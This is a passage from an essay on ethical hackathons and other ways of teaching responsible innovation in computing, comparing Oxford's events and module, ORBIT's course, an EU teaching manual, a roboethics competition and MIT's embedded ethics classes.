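The remaining proposal is to set a task that needs only a light output, such as a mock-up or a conceptual prototype, so that non-programmers can contribute throughout. The University of Oxford's general description of the format already allowed this. The week-long task in Nottingham had asked for a design and had opened with case studies, so the group was proposing to return to two things it had already tried. A mock-up also takes little work to change, which would have made it easier to speak up about Twitter's terms. But a team can draw a mock-up without obtaining any data, so it might never have to consider those terms.

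Tools that write code from a plain-language description can also reduce the technical work. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) describes a hackathon in which teams used them. About 15% of the participants came from outside computing, and they raised issues such as accessibility and inclusiveness that technical teams rarely brought up. But participants tended to stop developing their ideas once they had a workable one, so easier building did not automatically lead to more reflection.

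Lighter outputs would also require new judging criteria. If judges still measured "technical excellence" by how close a team came to a finished tool, teams would have a reason to keep coding even if the rules allowed them to stop at a sketch.

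## The format's place in computing education since 2019

The Oxford group ended its account of the Edinburgh weekend by promising deeper evaluations and more events, perhaps under the name "RI-athon". No event with that name is known, nor is a second evaluation. The format continued mainly as a training course for doctoral students, while the group's own undergraduate teaching was more conventional.

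At least one more ethical hackathon took place, run by ORBIT in June 2019 at Royal Holloway, University of London. Its subject, the security of satellite systems, was close to the one planned for the Ethicon of 2017. The source is *Orbit RRI Ethical Hackathon on Cyber Security* (2019), a short note by a guest speaker who talked about formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system has the security properties it should have. The note mentions a summary that praised how deeply participants came to understand responsible innovation, but it gives no figures and does not describe what the teams made.

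### A compulsory module at Oxford

At an online seminar on teaching AI ethics in November 2020, recorded by the University of Oxford, Webb presented the ethical hackathon as one of several educational activities, alongside ORBIT's doctoral training and a set of "awareness cards" from the UnBias project. The cards contain short exercises, such as deciding what information should go into an algorithm. Webb said that a much broader range of people had used the cards than the team expected, and that colleagues had since written more materials for facilitators.

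Her example of a hackathon task was still the social network from Nottingham. Teams first set out their network's ethos and then worked out how to put it into practice. She said the organisers made the challenge less technical than usual and included some formal teaching. But the Nottingham event already had both features, so they aren't evidence that the group had changed the format.

Webb then turned to a new course on ethics and responsible innovation, which she had developed with Max Van Kleek, an Oxford computer scientist. The course had first run the year before and was compulsory for first-year undergraduates in computer science, including those who combined it with mathematics or philosophy. Its four lectures covered moral theories, current controversies and practical methods such as responsible innovation. In its two practical sessions, small groups worked on cases. For one case,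 students imagined running an organisation that was about to use AI to screen job applicants, and decided how to prevent bias and reassure the human resources staff.

The students did much of the work of an ethical hackathon but did not have to build anything. Everyone in Edinburgh had applied to attend, whereas the module included students who would never have volunteered for a weekend event on ethics. Van Kleek divided them roughly into an eager minority, a reluctant majority and a "tricky" 20% who doubted whether they needed the course. He said the figures came from memory and were partly invented, so they are only a teacher's impression. Still, if such a group existed, a voluntary contest would probably miss most of it.

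Van Kleek thought it helped to have a computer scientist on the teaching team. Sceptical students noticed when someone used a term like "AI" loosely and concluded that the speaker did not know how the systems worked. They took criticism better from someone they saw as a colleague.

### Arguments that need time

Some of the discussions Van Kleek described would be hard to fit into a contest. One class read a paper on how passengers' ratings of Uber drivers may disadvantage women and minorities. A student asked how anyone knew that these drivers were not simply worse. Another replied that women have fewer accidents, and a third suggested that they might drive too slowly or be less pleasant to passengers. Van Kleek saw a problem with this kind of debate, because a sceptic can always think of one more explanation that isn't discrimination. He responded by giving weight to the experience of the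 people affected.

That answer is incomplete. Looking for other explanations is also part of good statistics, and a student could fairly ask what evidence would decide between them. But the exchange gave the class a chance to work on that question, whereas a team with a demonstration due on Sunday afternoon has good reason to avoid it.

A second argument came up repeatedly in the hiring exercise. Several students assumed that choosing a more diverse group of candidates meant moving down a ranked list and accepting lower quality. Others asked what the ranking measured, and one argued that above a certain threshold, differences in rank mostly reflect noise and past injustice. A team building a recruitment tool would have to take a position on this, even if only by sorting applicants by score.

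Van Kleek also found that students tended to believe any broken system could be fixed. He and Webb wanted them to see that some systems should not exist, giving examples such as software that claims to infer criminality from a face. This is a more serious difficulty for the hackathon than for the module, where a seminar group can conclude that nobody should build a system. A hackathon team that reaches that conclusion may have nothing to show the judges. The Edinburgh student who kept quiet about the Twitter data faced a milder version of this problem.

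The evidence that the module worked is informal. Students wrote reflections at the end, as coursework for the people who had taught them. Webb was pleased that some said they planned to use the ideas in activities outside their degree.

Webb gave another talk on the subject in June 2021, this time for mathematicians. According to the abstract (University of Oxford, 2021), she would describe her experiences of teaching ethics in computer science and discuss whether other departments could do the same. The abstract does not mention hackathons. She moved to Nottingham that August. Her staff profile, the University of Nottingham's *Helena Webb*, lists an undergraduate module called Software in Society and teaching on responsible innovation at the Horizon centre, whose students had taken part in the February 2018 event. It includes LabHack among her past projects but no ethical hackathon. She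 may still use parts of the format in class, but she has not published an account of doing so.

### ORBIT's one-day course

ORBIT began in January 2017 with EPSRC funding, according to the University of Oxford's *ORBIT*. The grant ended around the turn of 2022, and ORBIT then continued as a not-for-profit training organisation. It now sells the ethical hackathon as a course, mainly to Britain's centres for doctoral training (CDTs), which recruit and teach PhD students in yearly cohorts.

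The version on offer in 2026 lasts one day and takes up to 30 people in small teams. ORBIT's *Ethical Hackathons Training* recommends it for the start of a doctoral programme, when students are getting to know each other, or for a retreat at the end. An institution commissions the course for a whole group, and ORBIT adapts the exercises and case studies to it. Each team works on a technical brief with a clear social dimension and must build something concrete by the end of the day.

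ORBIT uses the AREA framework to write prompts that guide the teams' reflection throughout the build. The prompts directly address the main failure in Edinburgh, the neglect of ethics during building. The course description does not list them, but a team that wants to use people's posts might, for example, have to say at midday whose data it needs (anticipate), whether those people would object (engage), and what it will change as a result (act). This would give a student with a doubt an obvious moment to raise it.

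Prompts can also become a formality, as the mentors' reminders often did in Edinburgh. Their effect therefore depends largely on whether a team must answer a prompt before continuing, which ORBIT does not specify.

ORBIT's undated description, *Ethical Hackathons*, differs from the 2026 one. It credits the format to Oxford's Human Centred Computing group and limits the course to 15 people, who should already have taken an introductory workshop on responsible innovation. External moderators judge the entries on "responsibility" as well as on the usual qualities such as efficiency and safety. The 2026 description mentions no judges or prizes, and it suggests an induction day, which implies that beginners can attend. If the contest has been dropped, students no longer have that incentive to compete on ethics, or to neglect ethics while polishing a demonstration.

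The undated page also offers an online version that any number of people can complete at their own pace. It is hard to see what remains of an ethical hackathon if people no longer work in teams.

ORBIT names Oxford, Sheffield, Bath and Cardiff among the universities whose doctoral centres it has worked with, but they may not all have held hackathons. When ORBIT announced a partnership with Oxford's centre for autonomous intelligent machines, for instance, it mentioned its foundation training but not the hackathon. ORBIT sells the one-day course and describes it as "particularly effective" at inductions, but publishes no attendance figures or evaluation for it.

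### A European guide, and similar events

The idea also appeared elsewhere, apparently without much contact with Oxford. Mora-Cantallops and Ceccarelli (2022) wrote *Conducting Ethical AI Hackathons*, a manual for university teachers, as part of Trustworthy AI, a project with funding from the European Union's Erasmus+ programme. They say they will "pioneer" adapting hackathons to balance technical and social aims. They do not cite the hackathons that the Oxford group had been running for four years, and their only Oxford source explains a business-planning template.

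The manual divides the organiser's work into six steps:

1. Define the problem, the students and the expected result, four to six months ahead.
2. Settle the format, venue, mentors, code of conduct and prizes.
3. Choose a method for the teams to follow.
4. Prepare the students with workshops and a timetable.
5. Run the event.
6. Follow it up, and assess what the students learned.

The ethical content comes from the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The organiser picks one or a few of these requirements and pairs them with a realistic case. This is narrower than the Oxford approach, in which students have to find the issues themselves, but it gives beginners somewhere to start.

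The most useful part of the manual for a teacher is a seven-step method. A team states the problem, identifies the people it affects and thinks of possible solutions. It then goes through the ethical requirements, reshapes the solutions to fit them and makes a provisional choice. The team tests that choice by asking, for example, whether it would do harm, whether they could defend it in public, and whether it would still seem right to someone affected by it. Finally, the team reviews the earlier steps. The Edinburgh teams had no comparable procedure.

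The sample timetable also gives less time to group work than to other activities, the reverse of the Edinburgh weekend. It runs from three in the afternoon until the following evening, with only two hours labelled as group work. Three more hours go to sessions with mentors or experts, and the rest to talks, a card game, meals, team formation and presentations. Mora-Cantallops and Ceccarelli explain that the aim is to learn about ethics, not to produce a working prototype. They also recommend giving every participant a prize, even a symbolic one, because they fear that competition could discourage students from talking to other teams.

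Some of the suggested cases assume too much. In one, students design a system that lets teachers record and share pupils' behaviour in real time with other teachers, parents and administrators. The accompanying questions include whether users will know that an algorithm made a decision. A thoughtful team might object to the surveillance itself, but the brief does little to encourage this.

For assessment, students rate their own skills from 1 to 10 before and after the event. Of the 26 separate items, ten concern communication and teamwork, seven planning and self-awareness, five creativity, and only four trustworthy AI. One of those four is the student's knowledge of the hackathon itself. A class could therefore report a large average improvement without having learned any ethics. Like the confidence question in Edinburgh, the form measures only how skilled students think they are.

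Other universities run similar events. A doctoral centre at the University of Bristol holds a three-day challenge every year, in which mixed teams respond to a scenario from an outside organisation. Students must take part at least twice so they can apply what they learned the first time, according to the University of Bristol's *Responsible Innovation Challenge*. ANU's *Responsible Innovation Hackathon* (2023) reports that more than 180 graduate students from engineering and computer science attended the Australian National University's third such event. In 2025 a three-week online contest for start-up ideas drew 135 participants, according to Responsible AI UK's *Responsible AI IGNITION Startup Hackathon Wraps with Bold AI Solutions* (2025). Such events can therefore attract or accommodate many people, though that was never the main doubt about the format.

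### Robots

Jirotka's largest project in these years was RoboTIPS, an EPSRC fellowship that ran from March 2019 to February 2024, with the roboticist Alan Winfield of UWE Bristol as co-investigator. Its central idea, described in UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*, was an "Ethical Black Box" that records what a social robot does so that investigators can work out what went wrong after an accident. Webb explains in her University of Oxford staff profile, *Helena Webb*, that the researchers planned to try it out in incident investigations. No published account connects the project with an ethical hackathon.

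A separate competition, Roboethics to Design and Development, shows how a robotics version might work. It was part of the 2021 RO-MAN conference, and its organisers created a virtual home in which a robot fetches objects. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) lists the residents as a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The objects included alcohol, confidential papers and the mother's gun. Teams had to submit difficult situations as well as solutions to them.

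Seven teams tried, but only one, four graduate students from the University of Toronto, submitted a full entry. Their robot followed five rules, which included refusing any delivery that created a hazard and bringing no alcohol while the mother was out. Because the rules were explicit, the eleven judges could look for cases where they might fail. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) records several: the mother might be drunk and make a bad decision, two parents might disagree, or an armed burglar might break in and the robot might still refuse to bring the daughter the gun.

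This tested an ethical design more rigorously than anything recorded at the Oxford group's events. The organisers also polled 172 members of the public, mostly in the United States. About 43% thought the solution dealt effectively with the ethical challenges, and about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's choices were always good. The poll was a limited form of engagement, but it included people who were neither contestants nor experts.

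The low completion rate is harder to interpret because Robohub gives no reason for it. The task may have been too much work, although most of the teams registered for the Harare LabHack turned up, and they also had to build in advance. The RO-MAN judges had only one entry to criticise and nothing to compare it with, so the event worked better as a public discussion than as a competition.

### Ethics inside a course, or as an extra prize

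A university can add ethics to its existing courses instead of organising a special event. In Harvard's well-known Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers teach short modules within computing courses. Milo Phillips-Brown, a philosopher about to move from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to Oxford, described a similar effort at the 2020 seminar. His team had added ethical material to at least a dozen MIT classes.

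In one of them, students learn software design by building a toy version of Twitter called "Fritter". Each technical assignment comes with ethical questions. Students might have to say how they would design the site if their only goal were to get children addicted, or to stop disinformation from spreading. They then see that choices they had regarded as purely technical affect people in different ways.

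Peter Millican, the philosopher who chaired the seminar, objected that some students might find an addictive design exciting, and that learning to make one does not give anyone a reason to avoid it. Phillips-Brown agreed that the skill can be used either to make such designs or to avoid them. He wanted graduates to be "ready, willing and able" to act ethically, and thought willingness needed separate attention. He had tried to encourage it with a summer course for 70 students, who met in groups of about five with a graduate facilitator, heard no lectures and largely steered the discussions themselves. He also found that an ordinary philosophy course on the ethics of technology made some engineering students keener on ethics in their own work.

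The main formats compare as follows.

| Format | Who teaches the ethics | Time | What students produce | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh ethical hackathon | Guest speakers and mentors | A weekend | A tool and a short presentation | Five pairs of confidence ratings, interviews, observation |
| ORBIT's course in 2026 | ORBIT | One day | Something concrete, with reflection during the build | None published |
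| Trustworthy AI guide | Speakers and mentors | 24 to 36 hours | A proposal, which may be a prototype | A self-rating form, without results |
| Oxford's first-year module | A social scientist and a computer scientist | Four lectures, two practicals | Group exercises and written reflections | Teachers' impressions |
| Ethics in MIT's software class | An ethics team with the technical instructors | Spread over the assignments | Answers alongside technical work | Teachers' impressions |

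The approaches in the table can't be ranked, because nobody measured the same thing in any two rows. They do differ in timing. MIT students meet an ethical question each time they make a new kind of design decision and can apply the answer to the next assignment, while a hackathon gives them one attempt. But the MIT exercises don't in themselves give students a lawyer or a sociologist as a teammate. Embedding ethics in courses is also more demanding than it may seem because, as Phillips-Brown pointed out, it takes time from technical material and requires people who can teach it.

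The easiest alternative is to add an ethics prize to an ordinary hackathon. When organisers at Santa Clara University in California did so, 12 of the 27 teams submitted an ethical analysis, which is a respectable response for an extra task under time pressure but still fewer than half. A prize may mostly attract students who already care about ethics, much as a voluntary ethics weekend does. A team can also write its analysis after finishing its design, without changing the design.

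It is harder to tell whether any of this affects what students do later. Padiyath and colleagues' comparison can't show this, because people who had taken computing ethics courses may have differed from the rest from the start. Oxford's module and ORBIT's doctoral cohorts would allow a better test, because whole groups attend. Some months after the ethics course, a teacher could give students an ordinary technical assignment containing an unmentioned privacy problem and count how many noticed and dealt with it. Half the cohort could take the course after the test, as a comparison group.

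AI coding tools make the question of timing more pressing. If a team can have working software by lunchtime, it is harder to argue that there was no time for ethics. But teams may stop once the software works, as participants in the hackathon described in *Can you feel the vibes?* tended to do. An organiser would therefore have to plan the afternoon, and could, for example, have another team look for people whom the prototype might harm and then require its makers to revise it.
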